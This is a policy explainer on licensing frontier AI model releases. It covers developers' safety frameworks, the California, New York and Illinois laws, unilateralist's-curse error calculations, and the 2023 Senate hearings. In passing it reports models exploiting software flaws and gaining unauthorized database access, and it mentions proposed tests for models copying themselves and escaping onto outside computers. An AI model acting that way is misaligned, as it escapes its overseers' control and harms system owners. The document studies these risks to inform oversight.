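# Licensing Frontier AI Releases Through a Single Public Authority

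## Who decides on a release now, and what a license would change

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called developers, and they usually decide when other people may use them. Since 2023, some lawmakers and researchers have proposed giving that decision to a licensing authority, a single public body that could grant, refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw licenses. No developer could lawfully train or release a frontier model without a license. Governments have controlled reactors, medicines and aircraft in roughly this way for decades, but the idea is new for AI, and people often mean different things by "license".

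### How a developer releases a model today

Before a release, a developer's staff test the new model for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. They compare the results with a safety framework the company wrote and add safeguards where the framework calls for them. Senior people at the company then decide whether to release the model.

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one such framework, as voluntary. Its core is a table that pairs capability levels with protections. If a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate-level technical background make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to filter dangerous requests, control who gets exemptions from the filters, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. The company also publishes Risk Reports, which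 explain why it believes the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. It aims to have outside experts review these reports, but these experts have no vote. Under an earlier version of the policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision on whether a model stayed below a danger threshold.

A company can also rewrite its own framework. The first version of Anthropic's committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In February 2026 the company replaced that approach, arguing that a developer who pauses alone may leave the field to less careful rivals, and by July it had revised the new text four more times. Anthropic now separates its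 own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot commit to follow alone. It adds that third parties would probably be best at deciding which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are adequate. This would be fairly close to a licensing authority, though the policy leaves open whether the third parties would be public bodies or could block a release.

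The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is more critical. In its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball write that in the past two years all three top companies have backed away from their safety promises or found ways around them, and that no outside rule prevented this. ARI campaigns for binding federal rules, so it has a stake in this reading, but the published versions of Anthropic's policy confirm it for that company.

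Developers have been free to decide on their own releases, with one large exception. In June 2026 the US government held back Anthropic and OpenAI models. ARI calls this de facto licensing, meaning that developers wait for government consent though no statute requires it.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three US states have passed laws on frontier models. California was first, with the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) in 2025. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

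The central duty is much the same in all three. A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must cover certain subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, what protections it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it secures its weights, but the company decides the content. The list in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* includes a review of the protections "as part of the decision to deploy", which the developer makes itself.

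The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new model. For large developers, the report includes a summary of the risk assessments and their results. A company can publish the report and release the model at the same time, which gives outsiders no chance to object before the release.

Some states require developers to report safety incidents after release. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours to report a critical incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, while California allows 15 days, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a developer fails to follow the framework it wrote for itself. However, ARI concludes that no existing law requires a developer's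 safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

Illinois goes furthest, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies this duty as the main departure from the California and New York laws. The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties, and on its internal controls. The statute does not require the auditor to examine the models themselves, although the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* gives that impression. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer that fully followed a lax framework.

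From January 1, 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. This is a registration rather than a license, because it does not involve assessing whether any model is safe. The New York statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the company pays a share of the office's costs. A developer that fails to file in New York faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

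None of the three states makes a developer ask for permission. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and then checks their claims. They defend this as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to anything stricter.

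### What a license adds

A license is permission that a developer must get from a public authority before it can lawfully train or release a model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the broader term "approval regulation" for a system in which government must clear a product before it is developed, produced and marketed.

The easiest way to tell a license from its neighbors is to ask what happens if the public authority does nothing at all.

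| Instrument | How it works | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer files its identity and some basic facts | The release goes ahead once the filing is in |
| Testing without a veto | Government or outside experts test the model and report their findings | The release goes ahead |
| Audit | An independent reviewer checks whether the developer kept to its rules | The release goes ahead |
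| Emergency stop order | The authority halts or withdraws a model because of a particular danger | The release goes ahead and the model stays available |
| Liability | Injured people sue for damages, or the state seeks a penalty | The release goes ahead; any payment comes after the harm |
| License | The developer submits evidence, and the authority grants, refuses or sets conditions | The developer has to wait |

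The stop order is the closest relative of a license, since both can keep a model off the market. They differ in who has to move first. With a stop order, officials must notice the danger, gather evidence and act in time, perhaps within days of a release. With a license, the developer has to make its case before anything happens, and official slowness costs the developer instead of the public. (It costs the public too, if the model would have been useful.)

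These distinctions are less clear in practice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparative index of how well governments can control AI, uses a single indicator for "approval, licensing or filing requirements", although a filing that no official can refuse works quite differently from an approval. ARI wants every frontier model to pass an evaluation before public release, and wants a fixed procedure for pausing or prohibiting dangerous ones. Whether that amounts to licensing depends on whether a developer may release a model before the government has answered, which ARI's principles do not specify.

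### Permission to train and permission to release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early and detailed discussion of licenses for frontier models. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers, though they did not necessarily agree with every claim. The paper proposed that governments first develop safety standards, then find out what developers are doing, and then find ways to enforce the standards. Licensing was the strictest enforcement tool it considered. It argued that a license can prevent a violation, whereas penalties from a supervisory authority come after one.

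A license could apply at two points. A license to release would work much like drug approval. The developer would have to show that the model meets the safety standards, and would keep the license only as long as it continued to meet them. A license to train would apply earlier, before the model exists.

Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons to license a model's development as well as its release. A model can be stolen or leaked before release. Companies also use new models internally and test them on small groups, so the line between development and release is hard to draw, and some models may be used extensively inside a company without ever going on general sale. The California, New York and Illinois laws count a model as deployed only once a third party can use it, so they separately require developers to summarize the risks from their internal use every three months.

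A license to train could require protection against theft, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each training run. Anderljung and colleagues cited two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate and must fly under restrictions, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections. They added that an authority could license either the activity or the whole company, for both training and release.

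Officials deciding on a license to train have to judge a plan, which is a weakness. Anderljung and colleagues stressed that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so at that stage an authority can check a company's security and procedures but can only guess at what the model will be able to do. A license to release lets the authority examine the finished model, but it comes too late to prevent theft or internal misuse before release.

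*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a gradual route to a license to train. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, structured as an argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually regulators might have to approve particular runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches. The paper argues that sharing an assessment would add little burden, because companies already plan these expensive runs carefully. That seems right for the early steps, but it does not hold for the last one, where the company would have to wait for approval and could be refused.

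In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought it was too early to require licenses. They wrote that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and that applying it to the models of that year could create burdens out of proportion to the danger. They also worried that rushed rules would become entrenched before anyone understood the technology well. Their judgment depended on the state of AI at the time, and the evidence has since changed. Singer and colleagues report that models have now found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

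### Why a single decider

The main theoretical argument for one authority holds even if no developer is greedy or reckless. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a sports team planning a surprise birthday party for its coach. Most of the players think the surprise is the best part, but one sincerely believes the coach would enjoy knowing in advance and gives it away, which ends the surprise for everybody.

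Every player in the story wants what is best for the coach, and each makes an honest guess about what that is. Their guesses differ, and any one player can reveal the secret, so the outcome depends on the player most in favor of telling. A team of three will probably keep the secret, but on a team of thirty somebody is likely to misjudge and tell. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the act happens more often than it should, because the actor with the most optimistic estimate decides. They show with a simple mathematical model that the chance of a mistaken act rises with the number of actors.

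The player corresponds to a developer and the secret to a dangerous capability, though the analogy is imperfect because each company releases its own model and the models differ. Still, once one developer has put a capability into general use, the others' restraint protects very little. Commercial rivalry makes matters worse, but it is a separate problem, since the curse would operate even among pure altruists. Anthropic's fear that the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace is about this rivalry.

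A single authority removes the unilateralist's curse among the developers it covers, because the most optimistic of them can no longer act on its own estimate, however many want to go ahead. Developers outside the authority's reach, such as those in another country, still can. The number of authorities also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse where any member of a group can block an action, as with the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. If several agencies each had to approve a release, the most pessimistic of them would decide.

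A single authority can wrongly approve a release that does more harm than good, or wrongly block or delay one that would have done more good than harm. The second error is much harder to notice, because the people who would have benefited usually never find out. When many developers decide independently, a good model that one company holds back may well come from another, but if the only licensing authority refuses a release, developers cannot apply elsewhere.

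The authority may also go wrong systematically through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, even without bribery. Anderljung and colleagues traced the risk to officials who know less than the companies and come to depend on them for information. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that AI regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. Both conditions would make a licensing authority harder to design. Anderljung and colleagues listed remedies including independent experts, staff rotation and a waiting period before former officials may work for the companies they oversaw.

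Only experience can show how often a licensing authority wrongly approves or wrongly refuses a release, and how quickly the industry captures it. AI licensing has almost no history to draw on, but licensing in other industries does. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* uses three US agencies as models: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reactors, the Food and Drug Administration for medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft. Each has spent decades approving or refusing products that can kill people, under pressure from the industry it oversees. The comparison is limited because reactor designs change slowly and a drug has a few known uses, while a frontier model has a great many uses and a successor within months. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* predicts that an AI approval scheme will be more flexible than the older regimes, but gives no example of an approval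 agency that has achieved this.

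## One regulator's errors compared with those of many developers

A licensing authority would replace many developers' fallible judgments with a single fallible one. Whether that helps depends on how often developers and the regulator misjudge a release and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The mathematics behind the unilateralist's curse can give a rough numerical comparison. Nobody has measured how well developers or officials predict the effects of a frontier release, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they show which facts the case for a license depends on.

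### How the calculation works

Suppose several developers could each release the same dangerous capability. Let V be the true value of the release to society, which is positive if the release would do more good than harm. Nobody knows V, so each developer forms an estimate, equal to V plus an error, and releases if the estimate is above zero. In the version that Bostrom and colleagues work through, the errors are independent, average out to zero and follow a bell curve (the normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical error, so the net harm from a release with V = −1 is about as large as a typical error.

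When V is negative, a developer wrongly releases if its error is greater than −V. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is smaller than x. One developer then holds back with probability F(−V), and all N developers hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that at least one of them releases is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

If V = −1, the normal distribution gives F(1) = 0.841, so a lone decider wrongly releases 16% of the time. Five developers all hold back only 42% of the time (0.841^5), so at least one releases 58% of the time. With four developers, at least one releases about half the time. Each developer is as careful as the lone decider, but the group has more chances to make the same mistake.

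If V = +1, the release would do good. A lone decider wrongly refuses when its error falls below −1, which also happens 16% of the time. With five developers, the public goes without the release only if all five make that error, about once in 10,000 cases.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the lone decider with an arbitrary norm under which only the tallest person able to act may do so. This removes the unilateralist's curse, even though height has nothing to do with judgment, because it leaves only one chance to err. The licensing authority in this calculation is like the tallest person. It knows no more than any developer, and its only advantage is that it decides alone. Bostrom and colleagues add that the norm gives no protection against the tallest person's own biases.

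The error rates depend heavily on the size of V. At V = −2, the lone decider wrongly releases 2% of the time, and at least one of five developers does so 11% of the time. At V = −3, both figures are below 1%. Almost nobody misjudges a harm that is large compared with everyone's uncertainty, so the curse mainly concerns releases that are hard to judge, which may still include the worst ones. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that there is little data on small chances of extreme harm, so people have to rely on theoretical models, their views differ widely, and the curse is stronger. He gives future AI as an example.

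### Weighing the two errors

Suppose developers complete 1,000 models, 50 of which would do harm if released. Suppose also that every model lies one standard deviation above or below zero, and that any of five developers could release it.

| Who decides | Harmful releases that go ahead, out of 50 | Good releases that never happen, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, each alone | 29 | fewer than 1 |
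| One regulator | 8 | 151 |

The regulator prevents 21 harmful releases and blocks 151 good ones. It does better than the developers only if the average harmful release does more than about 7 times as much harm as the average good release does good (151 divided by 21). The calculation treats a release's distance from zero as a measure of how hard it is to judge, separate from the stakes, so a harmful release can matter far more than a good one without being any easier to spot.

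The break-even ratio of harm to benefit depends heavily on how common harmful releases are. It is roughly 0.38 times the number of good releases per harmful release. If half of all releases were harmful, a regulator would do better even if the harm were only 0.4 times the benefit. If one in a hundred were harmful, the harm would have to be 37 times the benefit for the regulator to do better.

Much of the argument about the unilateralist's curse concerns these two quantities. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, lists people who did great good by acting against prevailing opinion, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It argues that conformity, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of improving anything already hold back too many useful initiatives. In the terms used here, the essay's position is that harmful initiatives are rare, so the break-even point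 is high. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule against acting alone might not have helped historically. But in an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) suggest that the good record of science and innovation may amount to one lucky bet that a great many people shared. If so, that record is weaker evidence about the next technology than a long series of independent successes would be.

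Stakes also vary between fields. Armstrong observes that most entrepreneurs pursue projects that are probably worthless, and that society still gains from their trying. A failed business usually does little harm to anyone but its founders and investors, so the ratio of harm to benefit is low and many deciders are better than one. In AI, a release that could help someone build a biological weapon could easily reach a ratio of 7, but a routine chatbot upgrade is unlikely to. This difference supports Anderljung and colleagues' view that licensing suits only the highest-risk activities.

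### A regulator that leans one way

So far the regulator's errors have been assumed to be random. Real officials may also err consistently in one direction. Officials captured by the industry will judge releases too favorably, and officials who expect blame for disasters but never for delays will judge them too harshly. Shifting the regulator's estimates up or down by a constant gives a rough idea of how much bias licensing can tolerate. The table again assumes that one release in twenty is harmful, and it measures the bias in standard deviations.

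| Regulator's lean | Harmful releases approved | Good releases refused | Ratio of harm to benefit above which the regulator beats five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 toward refusal | 2% | 50% | 17 |
| 0.5 toward refusal | 7% | 31% | 11 |
| None | 16% | 16% | 7 |
| 0.5 toward approval | 31% | 7% | 4.7 |
| 1 toward approval | 50% | 2% | 5.5 |
| 1.2 toward approval | 58% | 1% | The regulator never does better |

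With a lean of about 1.2 toward approval, the regulator lets through as many harmful releases as five independent developers would, and still refuses a few good ones. The license is then no better at blocking harmful releases and worse at allowing good ones. A lean this large is severe, because officials would on average rate a harmful release as mildly beneficial.

The comparison also favors the developers by assuming that they don't lean toward approval. A captured regulator has usually absorbed its optimism from the industry. If the regulator and all five developers lean toward approval by half a standard deviation, the regulator approves 31% of harmful releases, while 84% get approval from at least one developer. Capture therefore weakens the case for a license much less than it first appears, unless officials become more optimistic than the companies they oversee.

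A regulator that leans toward refusal stops nearly all harmful releases, but it also blocks so many good ones that the break-even ratio rises from 7 to 11 or 17.

The 4.7 in the table may look odd because a regulator that leans toward approval is more useful when stakes are moderate. Nineteen out of twenty releases are good, so an official who treats a doubtful case as equally likely to be good or harmful is too suspicious. An even-handed regulator is best only when the harm from a bad release is exactly 19 times the benefit of a good one. Officials should lean toward approval below that ratio and toward refusal above it. If the harm were 100 times the benefit, the best lean would be about 0.8 toward refusal, which people would call excessive caution in another setting.

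### Shared errors and developers who correct for the curse

Five developers who run similar tests on similar models will tend to make similar errors. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a common source, the chance that at least one wrongly releases at V = −1 falls from 58% to 41%, and the chance that all five withhold a good release rises to about 1.5%. The regulator's advantage therefore shrinks, and the break-even ratio rises from 7 to about 11. If the developers' errors were completely shared, the five would act like a single developer, and a regulator no better informed than they are would change nothing.

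Developers could also allow for the curse themselves, much as experienced auction bidders allow for a similar one. The winner of an auction is usually whoever overestimated the item most, so careful bidders offer less than their own estimate. A careful developer would reason that its decision matters only if nobody else releases. In that case everyone else judged the release harmful, so its own favorable estimate is probably too high.

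Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this calls for, assuming that V varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Two developers should each release only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four developers only if it exceeds 1. In the earlier example, the threshold for four cuts the chance of a wrongful release from 50% to 9%, and all four withhold a good release 6% of the time. Both error rates are lower than the lone regulator's 16%. Four separate estimates contain more information than one, and a regulator that relies only on its own judgment ignores most of it.

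A licensing authority could recover that information by collecting the companies' estimates. If it averaged five independent estimates, it would err only 1.3% of the time in either direction. It would need honest estimates from the companies, or several well-informed people of its own, which is one reason to have its members vote. A licensing authority that pools evidence is therefore a much stronger proposal than one that relies on a single estimate of its own.

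Self-correction works less well when people have only a rough impression. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, another online essay, considers scientists deciding whether to publish a risky paper, where each has only a yes-or-no impression. With fifteen scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time, it is rational for each to publish only about 15% of the time when their impression is favorable. A harmful paper would still be published in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% if everyone acts on their own impression and 25% if one scientist decides. Because the impressions are only yes or no, nobody can wait for especially strong evidence. The essay concludes that a majority vote would err less than 2% of the time under these assumptions.

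People who share a goal have good reason to keep to such a policy. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) considers identical agents who all want the same outcome. If no small change to their common strategy would improve the result for the group, no agent can improve it by departing from the strategy alone. The argument does not apply to companies competing for customers, because a company can gain from a release that the group as a whole would rather avoid.

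### Developers outside the license

Suppose the license covers three of the five developers, and the other two operate where the law does not reach, as Chinese companies might. The regulator and the two outside developers then make three independent decisions, so at V = −1 the chance of a wrongful release is 1 − 0.841^3, or 40%. The license has cut the risk from 58% to 40%, whereas covering all five developers would have cut it to 16%. Even a regulator that refused every application could not get the risk below 29%, because the two outside developers could still release their models.

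The leaky license also prevents fewer good releases. A good release fails to appear only if the regulator and both outsiders wrongly hold back, which happens 0.4% of the time. On these assumptions, the leaky license does better than five developers who are free to release, even when the harm of a bad release is only about 0.4 times the benefit of a good one. This result assumes that the public gains as much from a foreign release as from a domestic one. A government worried about losing its industry or relying on foreign models would not accept that assumption.

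Adding regulators does not solve the problem if each has its own territory. Bostrom and colleagues note that when everyone defers to national law on an international matter, the unilateralist's curse reappears between nations, because the country with the most favorable estimate allows the act. If three national authorities could each license the release, they would wrongly allow it 40% of the time, the same rate as with one authority and two unlicensed developers.

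### Refusals can be revisited

The calculation treats every decision as final, which is accurate for some releases. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them, and the developer cannot take them back or see what people do with them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such releases as irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, but not the reverse.

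An authority can reverse its refusal of a license. If officials approve a good model at the second attempt, the public loses only the benefits it would have provided in the meantime. If that loss is a tenth of the model's total benefit, and officials continue to refuse the harmful models, the break-even ratio falls from 7 to about 0.7. The loss could be far larger for frontier models, because a year's wait could use up most of a model's useful life. The ratio would then rise back toward 7.

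Allowing resubmission also helps harmful releases get approved. If officials judge each resubmission afresh, with a new independent error, a release with V = −1 has a 29% chance of approval within two attempts and a 58% chance within five. One regulator that ignores its earlier judgments is then no better than five developers. The authority has to weigh new evidence together with the old, and ask why a model that failed before should pass now.

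An early mistake matters less when there are later checks. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because drug development has many later stages for finding dangers. A developer that offers a model through its own servers can still restrict or withdraw it after release, although it cannot undo harm that has already happened, but a developer that publishes weights has no later stage to rely on. This is a good reason to be stricter about published weights than about other releases.

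Bostrom and colleagues say that a milder version of the curse remains even when a mistake can be reversed, since undoing it wastes resources and the damage may occur before anyone notices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also discusses judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, and warns that small increases can add up to a large one. An authority that considered each release separately could approve twenty in a row, each adding only a little risk, without ever deciding whether to accept the total.

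### Where the comparison fits AI badly

The calculation assumes that a release has the same value whoever makes it, which is sometimes roughly true. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. Any of these developers could have released a similar capability to the public, which is close to the situation Bostrom and colleagues describe.

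At the frontier, often only one developer has a given capability. There is then no unilateralist's curse, and a license replaces the company's judgment with the government's until rivals catch up. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a study of when to release models that both attackers and defenders can use, finds that the welfare effect of a release depends on how much more capable the new model is than existing ones, rather than on its absolute capability. One of its cases is the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. The study also compares a public release with a "pre-release", which gives the new model to defenders first and leaves attackers a generation behind. A licensing authority could require a similar pre-release as a condition of approval, an option that a yes-or-no calculation leaves out.

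The regulator's estimate may also depend on the developer's. If officials see only the company's own test results and interpret them as the company does, they will approve whatever it submits. In that case, five developers wrongly release 58% of the time, the same as without a license.

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a less extreme version of this problem. A firm knows more about its product than the regulator does. It can run experiments whose results both sides see, then submit the product or abandon it. The regulator wants a higher standard of quality than the firm does and can reject the product. Firms with poor products often give up before applying, so the regulator prevents some harm without rejecting anything. But the regulator cannot reliably distinguish products that meet its standard from those just below it.

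A regulator's errors also depend on who applies. When the testing period is short, Carpenter and Ting expect bad approvals to be more common for large firms, which can experiment cheaply, and wrongful refusals to be more common for small firms. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. AI seems closer to the short case, since new frontier models arrive every few months. A licensing authority might therefore be too easy on the biggest developers and too hard on their smaller competitors, even without regulatory capture.

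The most important assumption is that everyone wants what is best for society, but developers also want to win. The private gain from releasing biases them toward approval. If that bias is one standard deviation, each developer goes ahead with half of all harmful releases, and at least one of five goes ahead with 97% of them. A regulator with no stake in the race approves only 16%.

Competition may even make danger less of a deterrent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models companies racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). In the model, a catastrophe would hurt the company that deploys first and its rival equally, so the prospect of one doesn't affect a company's choice between going first and going second. Rational companies may therefore deploy even when the expected value for society is negative, and greater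 danger widens the range of cases in which they do.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three developers racing from the automation of machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. They take 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. If only one developer follows the slower rule, the others slow down only part of the way. Gan's inputs come from a scenario in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The rule also limits how fast companies do research, which a license to release would not do directly.

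*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone. A single authority could relieve that pressure among the companies it covers, which is a stronger argument for licensing than honest disagreement about V. But officials can feel competitive pressure too if they believe their country is in a race. If this shifts their estimates toward approval by one standard deviation, they will license half of all harmful releases.

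## The 2023 Senate hearings and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The idea of a federal license for AI models reached the US Senate on May 16, 2023, when a Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The three witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for challenging the AI industry's claims; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. All three asked for regulation, but they disagreed about whether a new agency should decide which models reach the public.

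### Altman's licensing agency

According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman wanted a new agency that would license work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit compliance.

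Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for licensing should be set. Altman said the computing power used in training would be the easiest measure, but the threshold would have to move as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which is harder to define but more accurate. Asked for examples, he suggested models that can manipulate people's beliefs and models that could help create new biological agents.

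Altman wanted licenses for the systems that would come as companies approached artificial general intelligence, not for the models of 2023. He described these future systems in reply to Senator Mazie Hirono, who had remarked that nobody needs a licensing scheme to make companies label AI-generated images. Startups, academic researchers and open-source developers below the licensing threshold would face lighter rules. He warned that a new agency could slow American companies while China moved ahead, and that it could impose costs that OpenAI or Google could bear but a small company could not.

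Senator Lindsey Graham compared the plan to nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license a reactor before anyone can build it. He thought a company that could lose its license, and with it its business, would have a strong incentive to be careful, and Altman agreed.

### Marcus's safety review

Marcus also wanted a new cabinet-level agency. He said existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission could deal with some of the risks, but there were too many risks and too much to keep up with for agencies with other main jobs. He modeled the review on the Food and Drug Administration's. A developer would make a safety case explaining why a product's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it before the developer could get a license.

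Altman based his threshold on what a model can do, whereas Marcus was mainly concerned with how many people would use it. Marcus told Kennedy that somebody has to look at a system before a company introduces it to a hundred million people. He suggested that companies could release a system to one million or ten million people and find the problems at that scale before expanding further. Officials cannot foresee everything from tests, and a limited release partly helps with this because it produces evidence that laboratory testing does not.

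Marcus also wanted a monitoring agency that could recall products. His example was Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had advised a journalist to get a divorce. Marcus would have withdrawn it temporarily, but Microsoft kept it available. Another of his examples shows how hard review before release would be. After OpenAI added plug-ins to ChatGPT, outside programmers quickly built AutoGPT, which let a model use the internet and work with source code with much less supervision. An official reviewing the plug-ins would have had to predict what outside programmers would build with them.

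### Montgomery's case for regulating uses

IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Under this "precision regulation", the strictest rules would apply where AI could do the most harm to people. For instance, a company using an algorithm in elections would have to disclose the algorithm's data and performance. Montgomery argued that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, and that waiting for a new agency would delay action on harms already happening. She added that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is responsible whether a person or an AI tool made the decision.

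Several senators doubted that this was enough. Christopher Coons said the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers. Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a rule about uses would be hard to apply to the tool itself. Cory Booker added that nobody yet knew what all the highest-risk uses were. Montgomery conceded that some AI tools might need a license and told Booker she could imagine a need for a specialized agency.

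Her approach works best when a known organization, such as a bank or an employer, uses AI for a known purpose. IBM sells mainly to such organizations. Her approach works less well for a general-purpose model that anyone can use, because a person trying to make a weapon will not file an impact assessment.

### Doubts about a new agency

Hawley objected that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies in federal court, so that many private citizens could act instead of one office. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps, such as who is responsible for mass-produced misinformation. He also acknowledged the danger of capture, in which rules might look strict but do little except keep out small companies that could not afford to comply.

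Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, worried that a regulator would lack expertise. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but if they had no scientists of their own, the companies would "run circles around 'em". An agency without scientists would mostly repeat the developers' estimates.

### The July and September hearings

On July 25, the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Seven AI companies had just made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal called those commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" and concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency.

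*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) contained the most detailed proposal. Anthropic had spent six months studying biological misuse with outside experts and found that the models of the time could supply some of the specialized steps in making a weapon, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing steps within two to three years. He wanted Congress to require models to pass safety tests at regular points during training and again before release. He wrote that the standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

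In his written testimony, Amodei proposed that models pass a test before release, which is in effect a license, though he did not call it one. He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specializes in measurement, as the overseer. He also admitted that the science of testing was in its infancy and that it was hard to learn all of a model's bad behaviors without first releasing it widely. An authority relying on such tests could wrongly approve a model even if its officials were competent and independent.

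Bengio told the subcommittee that regulation would require licenses for people and organizations, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm, independent audits, and restrictions on systems with unacceptable risks. He also wanted governments to prevent further releases of large models' weights. Outsiders can cheaply adapt a published model, for example to run a disinformation campaign, but very few companies could afford to train one in 2023, so governments could still intervene at that stage.

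Russell supported licensing, a national agency and an international coordinating body. He also wanted the power to recall systems that break the rules, and an off switch for any system that copies itself or breaks into other computers. He said developers could not excuse such behavior by claiming it was too hard to prevent. This puts the whole burden of proof on the developer. Russell expected researchers to eventually build systems they could prove safe, which the law could then require. Applied strictly in 2023, his standard would have ruled out every large language model, because by his own account no one understood how they worked internally.

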